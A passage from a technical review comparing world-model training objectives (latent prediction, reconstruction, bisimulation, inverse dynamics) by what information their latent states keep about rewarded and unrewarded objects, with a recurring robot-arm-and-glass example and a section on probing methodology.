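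Restoring the reward-relevant bit took few reward labels. Probe accuracy reached 0.72 with rewards on about 200 (1 percent) of the 20,000 training transitions. It reached 0.77 with 2 percent, passing the study's threshold of 0.75, and 1.00 with 5 percent. Enlarging the latent state hadn't restored the bit without reward, but with reward a small state was enough. Accuracy was 1.00 for states of 16 to 512 numbers and 0.91 for 1,024, a dip that Pendharkar attributes to too little training for the larger model.

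An ideal encoder under Deep Bisimulation for Control would keep the bit that sets the reward, because the bit's two values lead to different rewards. The plain predictive model's latent states separated the two values by 0.105, compared with about 2.0 for the reconstruction model's, though this comparison used a single random start.

Pendharkar's study used tiny synthetic images with one feature of interest, mostly with three random starts per setting, and did not test large pretrained models. The finding that 400 labels are enough is especially unlikely to carry over, since a real reward depends on more than one clearly visible bit.

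### Losing the direction in which things fall

An encoder can also lose information that every controller needs. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small deviation grows unless corrected, such as the tilt of a pole balanced upright. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in linear systems, a controller that sees only the latent state can stabilise the system if and only if the encoder preserves every unstable mode. The paper also counts modes that neither grow nor shrink as unstable. It then proves that latent prediction with SIGReg can reach its minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode.

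A simplified form of their smallest example shows how. The state has an unstable part u and a stable part s, and one action a drives both:

$$u_{t+1}=1.25\,u_t+a_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=0.85\,s_t+0.6\,a_t$$

Suppose the latent state is a single number, and the encoder outputs s rescaled to variance 1. The next s depends only on the current s and the action, so a predictor can reach zero prediction loss. If s follows a bell curve, SIGReg is also at its minimum. The total loss is then as low as it can go, even though the latent state contains no information about u.

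If the system starts at u = 0.01 and s = 0.3, typical starting sizes in the example's training data, and runs for 20 steps with no action, s shrinks to about 0.012 and u grows to about 0.87, so the latent state is almost at rest while the system diverges.

The lemma shows only that training may discard the unstable part. An encoder that read only u would also predict perfectly, and would satisfy SIGReg equally well if u followed a bell curve. Which solution a network finds depends partly on the data. Toso and colleagues deliberately gave u much less variation than s, because data from a policy that avoids failure rarely contain the large deviations that reveal an unstable direction. Recordings of a careful robot would likewise contain few tipping glasses. In Toso and colleagues' system, the model trained with SIGReg learned a direction far from the unstable one, and the resulting controller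 failed.

Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) prove in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* that latent prediction losses have minima that discard unstable modes, however many steps the model predicts. They simulated a flexible 20-section arm that could lose its balance through one bending motion. With a controller built on a model trained with multi-step latent prediction and SIGReg, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. When they added a loss for reconstructing the arm's whole trajectory, the arm returned upright.

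To prevent this loss without a decoder, Toso and colleagues train a network to infer the whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states of a short stretch of experience. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, they prove that if this network makes no errors, the encoder can't discard any direction that the actions can reach within that stretch. If it did, two different action sequences from the same starting state would end in the same latent state, and no network could tell them apart.

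On CartPole with images, the remedy raised the success of a standard linear controller from 0 to 100 percent over ten trials, but it may not have done so by recovering lost information. A planner that samples many action sequences already succeeded in every trial without the remedy, and the encoder had received the true positions and velocities of the cart and pole alongside the images. The latent state therefore contained enough information to balance the pole, and the linear controller probably failed because the model was inaccurate near the upright position. The remedy improved planning more on a simulated two-legged walker, which covered 9.15 metres on average, against 0.06 and 0.66 metres for two versions trained with SIGReg.

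The remedy might help with the glass in one case, when the arm sweeps it over and returns to where it started. The first and last latent states then show the arm in the same place, so the fallen glass is the best remaining clue to what the arm did. A network given every intermediate step can infer the arm's movement directly and doesn't need the glass. This is an extrapolation from a theorem about linear systems, and knocking over a glass is far from linear. The study's three visual tasks don't test this case, since each contains a single moving body. When Toso and colleagues froze a pretrained image encoder and trained only the layers after it, inverse dynamics couldn't recover what the encoder had discarded.

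### Still scenery and moving objects

Latent prediction favours features that hardly change, and these can displace the objects that matter. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) built three simple games to measure this. In Pong, the agent moves both bats. In Dino, a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus or lose one of its hearts. In Golf, a ball rolls past moving bars on a wooden surface. Each game has at most eight quantities to represent, apart from velocities, and the latent state has 192 numbers, so its size was not the constraint.

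The researchers trained powerful nonlinear probes, which can recover information even when it is entangled. In the table, a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The tuned version of LeWM uses the best of ten SIGReg weights for each game.

| Object | Untrained encoder | LeWM | LeWM, tuned | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: ball | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
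| Pong: bats | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pong: score | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dino: cactus | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Dino: dinosaur | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Dino: hearts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Golf: moving bars | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Golf: wood surface | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

An encoder with random weights carried more information about the ball, the bats and the dinosaur than LeWM did after 10 million training episodes. Training with LeWM's default settings therefore removed information that was there from the start. In Dino, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000. A developer who watched only the training loss would have missed this change. Tuning solved the problem in Pong but not in the other two games.

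The Dino game is close to the glass example. LeWM's latent states kept the number of hearts, which reflects the harm, but largely lost the cactus that causes it. A planner using these states could steer the dinosaur into a cactus it had little information about. The number of hearts has the same advantage as the tablecloth's colour, because it starts at a random value in each episode and rarely changes. A glass that was already broken would share this advantage if broken and intact glasses were both common in the data, but the moment of breaking, like the approach of the cactus, would not.

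Inverse dynamics has the opposite weakness. It kept what the actions directly moved, such as the bats, the dinosaur and the golf ball, and lost most of the rest, including the score and the moving bars. Neither method reliably keeps information about a glass that the arm can break but doesn't usually touch.

MotionJEPA adds a loss based on the difference between two successive images. One network encodes this difference image, and another learns to predict that encoding from the two latent states. The prediction fails unless the latent states contain information about what moved. MotionJEPA applies SIGReg to the difference encodings and, more weakly, to the latent states, so static features survive as well. A glass shows up in the difference image when it shatters, but not while it stands still. This makes MotionJEPA the most promising of these methods for detecting when an object breaks,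 although Karmann and colleagues tested no object of that kind. The latent states also lose information as the model predicts ahead. The probe's error for the cactus rose from 0.01 on encoded images to 0.24 after five predicted steps.

The same pattern appeared in LeWM's own benchmark tasks when the researchers replaced the plain backgrounds with pieces of wood texture, a different piece for each episode. The texture was perfectly predictable but had no effect on the physics. In Push-T, the probe's average error for the agent's position was 121 units for LeWM and 8.6 for MotionJEPA. LeWM reached its goal in 4 percent of Push-T trials, against 78 percent for MotionJEPA. So LeWM's earlier success at keeping information about the block depended partly on the plain background.

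### Distractors that vanish from robot scenes

The latent state loses the most information about moving objects that don't respond to the robot. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained LeWAM, which uses the same prediction loss and SIGReg as LeWM but also learns to predict the actions in human demonstrations. It receives no reward, though the demonstrations carry information about the task. They added distractors to six simulated manipulation tasks: a moving dot and a sliding bar in Push-T, and two wobbling grey boxes, larger than the objects the robot had to handle, in each of the other five.

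Linear probes were then used to predict the distractors' positions and the task state. The score is the share of variance the probe explains, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Task state | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| LeWAM | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Model built on image reconstruction | 0.78 | 0.73 |

To see what LeWAM retained, Hegde and colleagues trained a decoder on its frozen latent states and had the model predict five frames ahead. In Push-T, the distractors were almost entirely missing from the decoded images. In Lift, where the arm picks up a block, the grey boxes were missing or in the wrong place. The researchers think the decoder hallucinated the misplaced boxes.

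Neither result proves that the information is gone. The probes were linear, so they could miss information encoded nonlinearly. A decoder can also omit an object that the latent state represents, as the missing ball in MuZero's Breakout pictures suggests. That explanation is less convincing here, because the boxes are larger than the task's objects and the probes agree with the decoder.

Hegde and colleagues see the missing boxes as an advantage because ignoring them leaves more capacity for the task. The boxes never touched anything or responded to the arm, so the robot could not damage them.

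## Do models that reconstruct pixels keep what the others lose?

In Hegde and colleagues' robot scenes and Pendharkar's tiny images, the models that reconstructed images kept features that decoder-free models lost. The reconstruction loss pushes the encoder to represent an object whether or not the reward depends on it. But the penalty for leaving out an object grows with the number of pixels it covers, so the encoder may still omit small objects. Information that the encoder captures can also be lost during a rollout.

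### The DreamerV3 loss

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the best-known world model that trains with a decoder. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with one set of training settings and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human data.

Its latent state has two parts. The recurrent part, h, carries memory from step to step. The other part, z, is a set of discrete codes that the encoder samples using h and the current image x. A rollout has no images, so a dynamics predictor samples z from h alone. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward r, the image, and a flag c for whether the episode continues. The loss at each step is

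$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L=\;&-\ln p(x\mid h,z)-\ln p(r\mid h,z)-\ln p(c\mid h,z)\\&+\max\big(1,\ \text{KL}[\bar q\,\|\,p]\big)+0.1\,\max\big(1,\ \text{KL}[q\,\|\,\bar p]\big)\end{aligned}$$

In the second line, q is the encoder's distribution over z and p is the predictor's. A bar marks a distribution that training treats as fixed. The first KL term trains the predictor to match the encoder. The second, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. Neither term has any effect below 1 nat. Without that floor, the encoder could lower both terms by producing codes that are trivial to predict and contain no information about the image.

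When an image contains something unpredictable, encoding it lowers the image term but raises the last KL term. The encoder's loss therefore falls only if the pixel error drops by more than a tenth of the added KL divergence.

DreamerV3 trains a policy and a value network on imagined rollouts of 16 steps. When it acts, the policy chooses actions directly, without comparing plans.

### What a missing object costs

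To see how the image term treats the table scene, suppose each image has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values between 0 and 1, and the image loss is the sum of squared errors. A television behind the table plays a video that fills 80 percent of the picture. The transparent glass covers 8 by 8 pixels and changes their colour values by only 0.1. A warning light of 2 by 2 pixels turns from black to red when the arm's motor overheats, which happens in one image in 10,000 and never affects the reward.

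| Error in the redrawn image | Pixels | Error per colour value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video slightly wrong everywhere | 3,277 | 0.1 | 98.3 |
| Glass missing | 64 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Light missing while it is on | 4 | 1.0, in red only | 4.0 |
| Light missing, averaged over all images | 4 | | 0.0004 |

Reconstructing the video slightly better lowers the loss more than drawing the glass does, and far more than drawing the light does. Encoding whether the light is on still lowers the loss overall. It takes about 0.001 nats per image, which adds 0.0001 to the weighted KL term, and it reduces the pixel error by 0.0004. A learner with unlimited capacity and time would therefore encode it, but a real network probably won't, because the video's error is about 250,000 times larger than the light's.

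*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) points out that standard benchmarks hide this mismatch, because their backgrounds stand still and the objects that matter fill much of the picture. Robot scenes are often different. *FOCUS* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia et al., 2025) compared Dreamer with a model that gives each object its own part of the latent state. In scenes with a food can or a banana, Dreamer reconstructed each object as a blurry patch. The paper attributes this to the weak error signal from small objects that contrast poorly with the background. Probes give better evidence than decoded pictures, which can leave out information that the latent state contains, as MuZero's missing ball showed.

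### A shape that jumps around

In the StarWM study, Zhang and colleagues built an environment called NoisyShape to measure what a reconstructing model keeps. Each image shows a circle, triangle, square or pentagon in one of three sizes and one of four colours. Two of the four actions step the colour forwards or backwards, and the other two step through the sizes and shapes. At every step, the shape moves to a random position and the background changes to a random frame from a collection of natural videos. The rewards are random noise, so the model can't learn from them which features to represent.

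The shape is a reasonable stand-in for the glass because actions change it and the reward doesn't depend on it. It is an easier case, though, since actions change it directly and often, while the arm has to hit the glass to affect it.

The researchers trained nonlinear probes on DreamerV3's latent states, both right after encoding and after 15 imagined steps, and repeated the test with simpler versions of the scene. The table shows how often the probes identified the type of shape correctly, as a percentage averaged over three training runs. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

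| Scene | DreamerV3, encoded | DreamerV3, 15 steps later | StarWM, 15 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, plain background | 100 | 100 | Not tested |
| Random position, plain background | 99.9 | 67.6 | 100.0 |
| Random position, random video frames | 69.4 | 29.0 | 99.6 |
| Random position, video played in order | 78.0 | 27.0 | 99.6 |

Without distractions, DreamerV3 kept the shape perfectly through the rollout. With only the position randomised, it lost the shape in about a third of cases. The model encoded the position almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.071 for always guessing the centre. The decoder needs the position to draw the shape in the right place, but no past observation or action helps to predict it.

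Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of shape to limited capacity, because the latent state uses some of its capacity for content that doesn't help prediction. Another possible reason is that the codes for shape and position are entangled. In a rollout, the predictor has to generate a new position at every step and feed it into the next prediction, so an error in position could also corrupt the shape. The probes don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, DreamerV3's policy learns from rollouts that have lost some of the shape information.

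Small size and transparency, both properties of a drinking glass, make the loss worse. In a version with two shapes, a probe on DreamerV3's encoded states identified the smaller one with only 40 percent accuracy, which fell to 25 percent, the same as guessing, during the rollout. When the researchers textured the object with video and blended it half into the background, accuracy for the texture was 52 percent on DreamerV3's encoded states and 25 percent after 15 steps.

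### Choosing what to redraw

StarWM keeps the decoder but limits what its rollouts have to contain. Its encoder divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, and four learned attention maps select parts of it for the dynamics model. The rest goes into a separate channel that helps reconstruct the image during training but is not used in rollouts.

An inverse dynamics loss and a contrastive loss train the attention. The contrastive loss makes the attended features of successive frames similar to each other and different from those of frames elsewhere in the training batch. Reconstruction errors don't affect the attention, so a large background can't attract it just because of its size. Reconstruction still pushes the latent state to keep visual detail within the selected regions.

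On NoisyShape, StarWM kept colour, size and shape but lost the random position almost completely, with an error close to that of guessing. To check whether it could represent position at all, Zhang and colleagues made the shape move in a straight line and bounce off the edges. StarWM then encoded the position well, with an error of 0.0008 against 0.135 for guessing, and the error rose to 0.015 after 15 steps. The same experiment used 20 background images. A probe identified the current image from DreamerV3's latent states 82.4 percent of the time, and from StarWM's 5.0 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

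Whether StarWM would keep the glass depends on what else is in the image. Another test added a second object that no action could affect, with a colour and position that differed between episodes but stayed fixed within each. Probes recovered the colour through the whole rollout. With random background frames, they also recovered the position, explaining about 80 percent of its variance. With a background video played in order, the probes explained at most 13 percent of the variance in position on encoded states, and after the rollout they did worse than guessing the average position.

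The contrastive loss explains the difference because it favours any feature that identifies the episode, and a continuous video does this as well as a stationary object does. Likewise, if a glass stands in front of a television, the video on the screen can identify the episode as well as the glass can.

StarWM was also trained on CALVIN, a set of photorealistic recordings of a robot arm handling blocks. While the arm moved a block, that block received 6.1 times as much attention as its area would predict, and the blocks standing still received 1.5 times. In a control that applied each attention map to the wrong frame, the still blocks received 2.0 times, so the model wasn't selecting them. Attention to the glass would probably rise only once the arm hit it, too late for a planner to steer around it. Attention is a cruder measure than a probe, though, because a probe may still recover information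 about a block that received little attention.

Using reward prediction as an additional signal to train the attention recovered passive objects that the reward depends on. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a fixed target in front of a continuous video, this raised the return from 391 to 789. Zhang and colleagues conclude that observations alone can't show whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters to the task, and that the weight of the contrastive loss reflects the designer's assumption about it. They propose using the reward to supply the missing information, but this wouldn't help with the glass, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

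TaskSense narrows the reconstruction in a similar way, multiplying the image by a learned mask before encoding and training the decoder to reconstruct only the masked image. Inverse dynamics again guides the mask. A penalty on the mask's total area encourages the model to leave out whatever the actions don't reveal, including a glass nobody has touched. TaskSense outperformed DreamerV3 in scenes with visual distractions.

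### The same model without a decoder

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, replaced only the reconstruction loss of DreamerV3 and left the other parts of the loss unchanged, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Their loss uses e, the encoder's summary of the image, and k, a linear projection of the latent state. The matrix C contains the correlations between the entries of k and e over a training batch:

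$$\mathcal L_{BT}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum pushes every entry of k to track the matching entry of e. The second, weighted by α, penalizes duplication between different entries. Neither sum is taken over pixels, so a large background has no automatic advantage, but unlike a pixel loss, they don't require e to contain any particular object.

Morihira and colleagues shrank the important parts of five control tasks. For example, they shrank a ball to a twelfth of its size and the pole on a cart to a twentieth of its width. R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The reward depends on every object they shrank, so the result shows that a model can do better without reconstruction when the rewarded objects are tiny, but it provides no evidence about the glass or the warning light.

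NoisyShape covers the missing case because its rewards are noise. The table shows the probes' percentage accuracy on random video frames, first on encoded states and then after 15 imagined steps.

| Model | Colour | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 99.9, then 99.7 | 98.9, then 87.5 | 69.4, then 29.0 |
| R2-Dreamer | 99.4, then 71.4 | 74.5, then 33.3 | 37.9, then 25.4 |
| StarWM | 100.0, then 100.0 | 100.0, then 100.0 | 99.9, then 99.6 |
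| Guessing | 25 | 33 | 25 |

Here the model with the decoder kept more information than the model without one, on every attribute and at both stages. Reconstruction therefore keeps some reward-irrelevant information that a decoder-free loss drops, though DreamerV3's advantage on shape had almost disappeared by the fifteenth step.

Judged by returns, a model that reconstructs pixels can look worse than one that doesn't. On a walking task in front of a video played in order, the decoder-free R2-Dreamer earned 936, while DreamerV3, which reconstructs pixels, earned 327. When the video frames were in random order, R2-Dreamer earned 158 and DreamerV3 earned 517. Rankings by return depend heavily on the kind of distraction, and all of these tasks reward the walker's own movement.

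### Blocks that the dynamics model left out

An earlier design used separate models to learn visual features and dynamics. In *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022) first trained an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder together) to reconstruct whole images after hiding 75 percent of the features from its early layers, and also to predict the reward. A dynamics model then learned to predict in the space of the autoencoder's frozen features, reconstructing those features instead of pixels.

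The separation helped with small objects. Across 50 simulated manipulation tasks, the method succeeded in 81.7 percent of trials, against 67.9 percent for DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. On a target-reaching task, it succeeded in more than 80 percent of trials and DreamerV2 in fewer than 20 percent. Seo and colleagues found that DreamerV2 failed to capture the target's position.

Their decoded images are also relevant to the glass. The autoencoder reconstructed the blocks that weren't the target, but the dynamics model's predictions left them out. Unlike the standing glass, an omitted block could well be something the arm has to avoid. The dynamics model's loss penalised leaving the blocks out, because the model had to reconstruct all the features, but the penalty wasn't enough to keep them in the images. The policy learns from the dynamics model's states, so the autoencoder's accurate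 reconstruction wouldn't protect a bystander's glass. Those states could still have contained information about the blocks that the decoder failed to reconstruct.

### Taking the decoder away

Several groups have removed the decoder, or its influence on the encoder, to see how much it contributes. Hafner and colleagues trained two altered versions of DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, one in which the reconstruction error no longer changed the latent states and one in which the reward and value errors no longer did. They concluded that performance depends mostly on reconstruction.

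*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports a similar test on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft that scores an agent on how many kinds of achievement it unlocks. It also tests replacing the decoder with a network that predicts the encoder's continuous summary of the next image.

| Signals that shape the latent state | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction, as in DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
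| No reconstruction and no substitute | 3.2% |
| Predicting the image summary instead | 16.2% |
| The same, without the reward signal | 12.7% |
| The same, without DreamerV3's two KL terms | 6.3% |

Reward prediction and the KL terms were a poor substitute for reconstruction, but latent prediction replaced it fully, judging by the score. Latent prediction also worked fairly well without reward, so most of the useful information came from predicting a summary of the next image. The experiment didn't test whether that summary also contained information irrelevant to the score.

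The results change again when the background moves. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) replaces Dreamer's decoder with a loss that trains the model to tell patches of the true future image from patches of other images in the batch, given the latent state and a sequence of actions. Li tested the model on three control tasks, with three training runs each. The contrastive model matched Dreamer on plain backgrounds. With natural video behind the robot, it did far better on all three tasks, while Dreamer made little progress. A third model, which predicted a slowly updated encoding of the future image, also matched Dreamer on plain backgrounds but barely improved on its starting performance when coloured balls moved behind the robot.

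Li attributes the contrastive model's success to not having to encode visual nuisances, which may be only partly true. A continuous background video also helps the model tell the true future from the alternatives, as StarWM's contrastive loss showed, so the latent state may contain much of the background and still support a good policy. Li measured only returns and training speed, not what the latent state contained.

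Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, trained a world model for robot manipulation that resembles LeWM but adds a decoder. A large pretrained model proposes 50 actions at a time from images and instructions, and a small policy corrects them in groups of five, using the world model's predicted latent states. This raised success on a benchmark of long tasks from 52.0 to 71.2 percent, and the improvement was smaller without the decoder. Tang and colleagues suggest that reconstruction preserves extra information that helps the policy.

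Such a benefit is plausible in their setup. The world model trains without reward, and a separate detector then learns to judge task success from the latent state. If the encoder has dropped a detail that distinguishes success from failure, the detector can't recover it, and any imagined reward that depends on it will be unreliable.

### Why planners and policies disagree

LeWM, by contrast, planned better without a decoder, as Tang and colleagues note. They argue that the findings are compatible because planning benefits from compact states that leave out visual detail, while policy learning benefits from richer ones. This explanation is a conjecture, because they didn't test the same world model with both a planner and a policy, and the studies used different tasks.

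How the system scores its predictions may matter more than whether it plans. A planner that scores rollouts against a goal image counts every difference, including irrelevant ones. Suppose the latent state contains the positions of the block and the glass in metres, and the goal image shows the block on the target and the glass where it now stands. One plan brings the block within 0.05 metres of the target but pushes the glass 0.20 metres aside. Another stops the block 0.10 metres from the target and doesn't touch the glass.

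| Latent state contains | Squared distance, glass pushed aside | Squared distance, glass untouched | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | Push the glass aside |
| Block and glass | 0.0425 | 0.0100 | Leave the glass alone |

A benchmark that checks only the block would score the richer latent state as worse, even though it is better for the owner of the glass. So some of the detail that lowers planning scores might be what people would want a robot to take into account, although much of that detail will be shadows and wood grain.

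A learned policy can avoid this problem because its network can learn to give the glass's position no weight, though it can't learn to use a position that the latent state doesn't contain. TD-MPC2 plans, but its learned reward and value predictors can also ignore irrelevant entries. This may be why adding a decoder to TD-MPC gave Matthies and colleagues mixed returns rather than clearly lower ones.

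### The objectives compared

The table compares the objectives on the rewarded block, the unrewarded glass, the television and the warning light. "Measured" entries come from an experiment that tested something close to the object, usually with a probe. "Inferred" entries follow from the loss or the returns. No experiment has tested all four objects together, and no entry for the warning light comes from a direct test.

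| Training objective | Rewarded block | Unrewarded glass the arm can move | Background video | Small, rare warning light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (DreamerV3) | Kept (measured) | Often kept when encoded, fades in rollouts (measured) | Kept (measured) | Probably lost (inferred) |
| Reconstruction of selected regions (StarWM) | Kept if the arm moves it (inferred) | Kept if actions often change it; its position can vanish while it stands still (measured) | Dropped (measured) | Probably lost (inferred) |
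| Redundancy reduction (R2-Dreamer) | Kept, even when tiny (inferred) | Mostly lost over random video (measured) | May be partly kept (inferred) | Probably lost (inferred) |
| Bisimulation (DBC) | Kept if rewards are frequent (inferred) | Suppressed, in a small maze (measured) | Gradually changing noise kept, independent noise suppressed (measured) | Dropped (inferred) |
| Reward, value and policy prediction (MuZero) | Kept (measured) | Not required (inferred) | Not required (inferred) | Not required (inferred) |
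| Reward, value and latent prediction (TD-MPC, TD-MPC2) | Kept (measured) | Not required (inferred) | Not required (inferred) | Not required (inferred) |
| Latent prediction without reward (LeWM) | Kept on plain backgrounds (measured) | Easily lost, in one-bit images (measured) | Moving distractors lost, fixed textures kept (measured) | Probably lost (inferred) |

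## How can one tell whether information is gone, hard to read or unused?

Most of the "measured" entries in that table rest on probes, whose scores are easy to misread. When a probe fails to tell an intact glass from a broken one, the latent state may lack that information or encode it in a form that this probe can't read. When a probe succeeds, the dynamics model and the planner may still not use the information.

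### Probing a frozen model

The researcher first freezes the world model, so that fitting the probe can't change the latent states. The simulator, or a person who looks at the recording, then labels every image, here as "intact" or "broken". The researcher encodes the images, fits a linear and a nonlinear probe to predict the labels, and tests both on held-out episodes. Holding out whole episodes matters because neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a probe trained on frame 41 can score well on frame 42 by memorising.

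*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models of Atari games. IRIS compresses each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in steps. Zhang took 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong and read the true positions and scores from the console's memory. Zhang then fitted both kinds of probe at every layer, repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest.

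The researcher then repeats the test on the imagined latent states that a planner scores. To do this, they encode only the first image, roll the dynamics model forward with the recorded actions, and label each predicted latent state with what happened at that moment. Applying the original probe to these states shows whether the rollout represents the glass in the same form as the encoder does, and fitting a new probe shows whether the information about the glass can be recovered at all.

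Information can be much harder to read from imagined states than from encoded ones. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, trained a small network to estimate how many time steps separate two latent states in TwoRoom, a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door. With LeWorldModel's released weights, the average error was 10.4 frames on encoded states and 18.0 when one of the two states was imagined, an increase of 74 percent. Training on both kinds of state cut the increase to 11 percent. With weights from a reproduction of LeWorldModel, the increase was only 3 percent before this change, so testing on those weights alone would have missed the problem.

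### Four controls

A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. The table shows Zhang's Breakout results for each model's best layer. The score is the share of variance the probe explains, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse.

| What the probe receives | Ball, horizontal position | Paddle position | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
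| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| States of a randomly initialised model | −1.21 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe on raw pixels checks whether the label can be learned from the observation at all. Here it recovered the paddle and the score almost perfectly, so the models only had to preserve them. It failed on the ball, which is plainly visible, so one failed pixel probe can't show that an image lacks a fact. For the glass, the comparison should therefore use a strong image classifier. If even that can't tell intact glasses from broken ones, a failed probe on the latent state is no evidence that the encoder dropped anything.

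An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. If a probe reads the glass equally well from both, training did nothing to make the glass readable. If the probe does better on the untrained encoder, as it did for the ball in Karmann and colleagues' Pong game, training made the information harder to recover. In Zhang's test the untrained model scored below zero on everything, so the architecture alone does not explain the trained models' high scores.

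Shuffling the labels destroys any connection between the latent states and the facts. If a probe trained on shuffled labels still does well on test data, the experiment has a flaw, such as the same episode appearing in both the training and test sets.

The last control checks whether the whole representation has collapsed by measuring its effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the latent states vary in. To compute it, the researcher divides the singular values of the matrix of latent states by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of these normalized values. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4. Normalized values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

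A high effective rank combined with a failed probe suggests that the encoder dropped this fact in particular. Pendharkar required an effective rank above 5 before calling a loss selective. In the study's second environment, however, the effective rank was between 2.75 and 4.61, and the encoder trained on reconstruction kept the bit perfectly with a rank of 3.30. The images there were simple, so a low rank didn't mean collapse. An encoder that keeps the fact on the same images is therefore a better reference point than a fixed threshold.

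Real collapse looks different, as Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. They trained LeWM on Push-T without SIGReg, the loss that keeps latent states spread out. A linear probe for the physical state then scored −6.14, and the planner's costs were nearly equal for all random plans, with the largest only about 0.5 percent above the smallest.

### How many bits has the probe found?

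Accuracy is a poor measure of a rare event. If the glass is broken in 5 percent of the test images, a probe that always answers "intact" is 95 percent accurate and has found nothing. Information theory offers a better measure, starting with the entropy of the labels, which is the uncertainty about the glass before anyone consults the latent state:

$$H(G)=-0.05\log_2 0.05-0.95\log_2 0.95\approx 0.286\text{ bits}$$

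The mutual information I(G;Z) is the amount by which the latent state Z reduces this uncertainty. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, but a probe provides a lower bound. The probe's cross-entropy, CE, is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the bound:

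$$I(G;Z)=H(G)-H(G\mid Z)\;\ge\;H(G)-\text{CE}$$

The inequality holds because the cross-entropy equals H(G|Z), the uncertainty about G that remains once Z is known, plus a KL divergence that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. That divergence is never negative, and it shrinks as the probe improves.

A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.20 bits therefore shows that the latent state contains at least 0.286 − 0.20 = 0.086 bits about the glass, or 30 percent of the uncertainty. Suppose the probe assigns a 29 percent chance of breakage to 140 of 1,000 images, including 40 that show a broken glass, and a 1.2 percent chance to the other 860, including 10 that show a broken glass. Its cross-entropy is almost exactly 0.20 bits, but because it never assigns breakage a chance above 50 percent, its accuracy is 95 percent, the same as that of a probe that has learned nothing.

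The bound can show that information is present but not that it is absent. A probe that gives every image a 1 percent chance of breakage has a cross-entropy of about 0.35 bits, which makes the bound negative. This happens because the probe is badly calibrated, regardless of what the latent state contains. The cross-entropy estimate will also be noisy if the test set is small, since 1,000 images contain only about 50 broken glasses.

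An encoder that gives every image its own latent state has, strictly speaking, lost no information. Pimentel and colleagues make the same point about the language model BERT. If every sentence gets its own representation, the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) therefore defines information relative to a limited amount of data and a probe that may not match the true probabilities. Under this definition, processing can increase the information that a probe can extract, which cannot happen with ordinary mutual information. This definition suits the glass example better, because an encoder can make the glass easier or harder to find without destroying any information. A researcher can compare how many labels a probe needs on latent states with how many a classifier needs on the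 images.

### When the probe reads the arm instead

Suppose the arm has just swept across the table in every recording of a broken glass. A probe can then predict breakage from the arm's position, even if the encoder ignored the glass. The bound would still be correct, since the latent state does contain information about whether the glass is broken. But that information would not help recognise a glass that a person had knocked over while the arm was elsewhere.

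This mistake is easier to make with imagined latent states. If the dynamics model correctly predicts the arm's path but wrongly predicts an intact glass, a new probe fitted to the imagined states can learn that this path breaks glasses. The prediction of breakage would then come from the probe rather than the world model.

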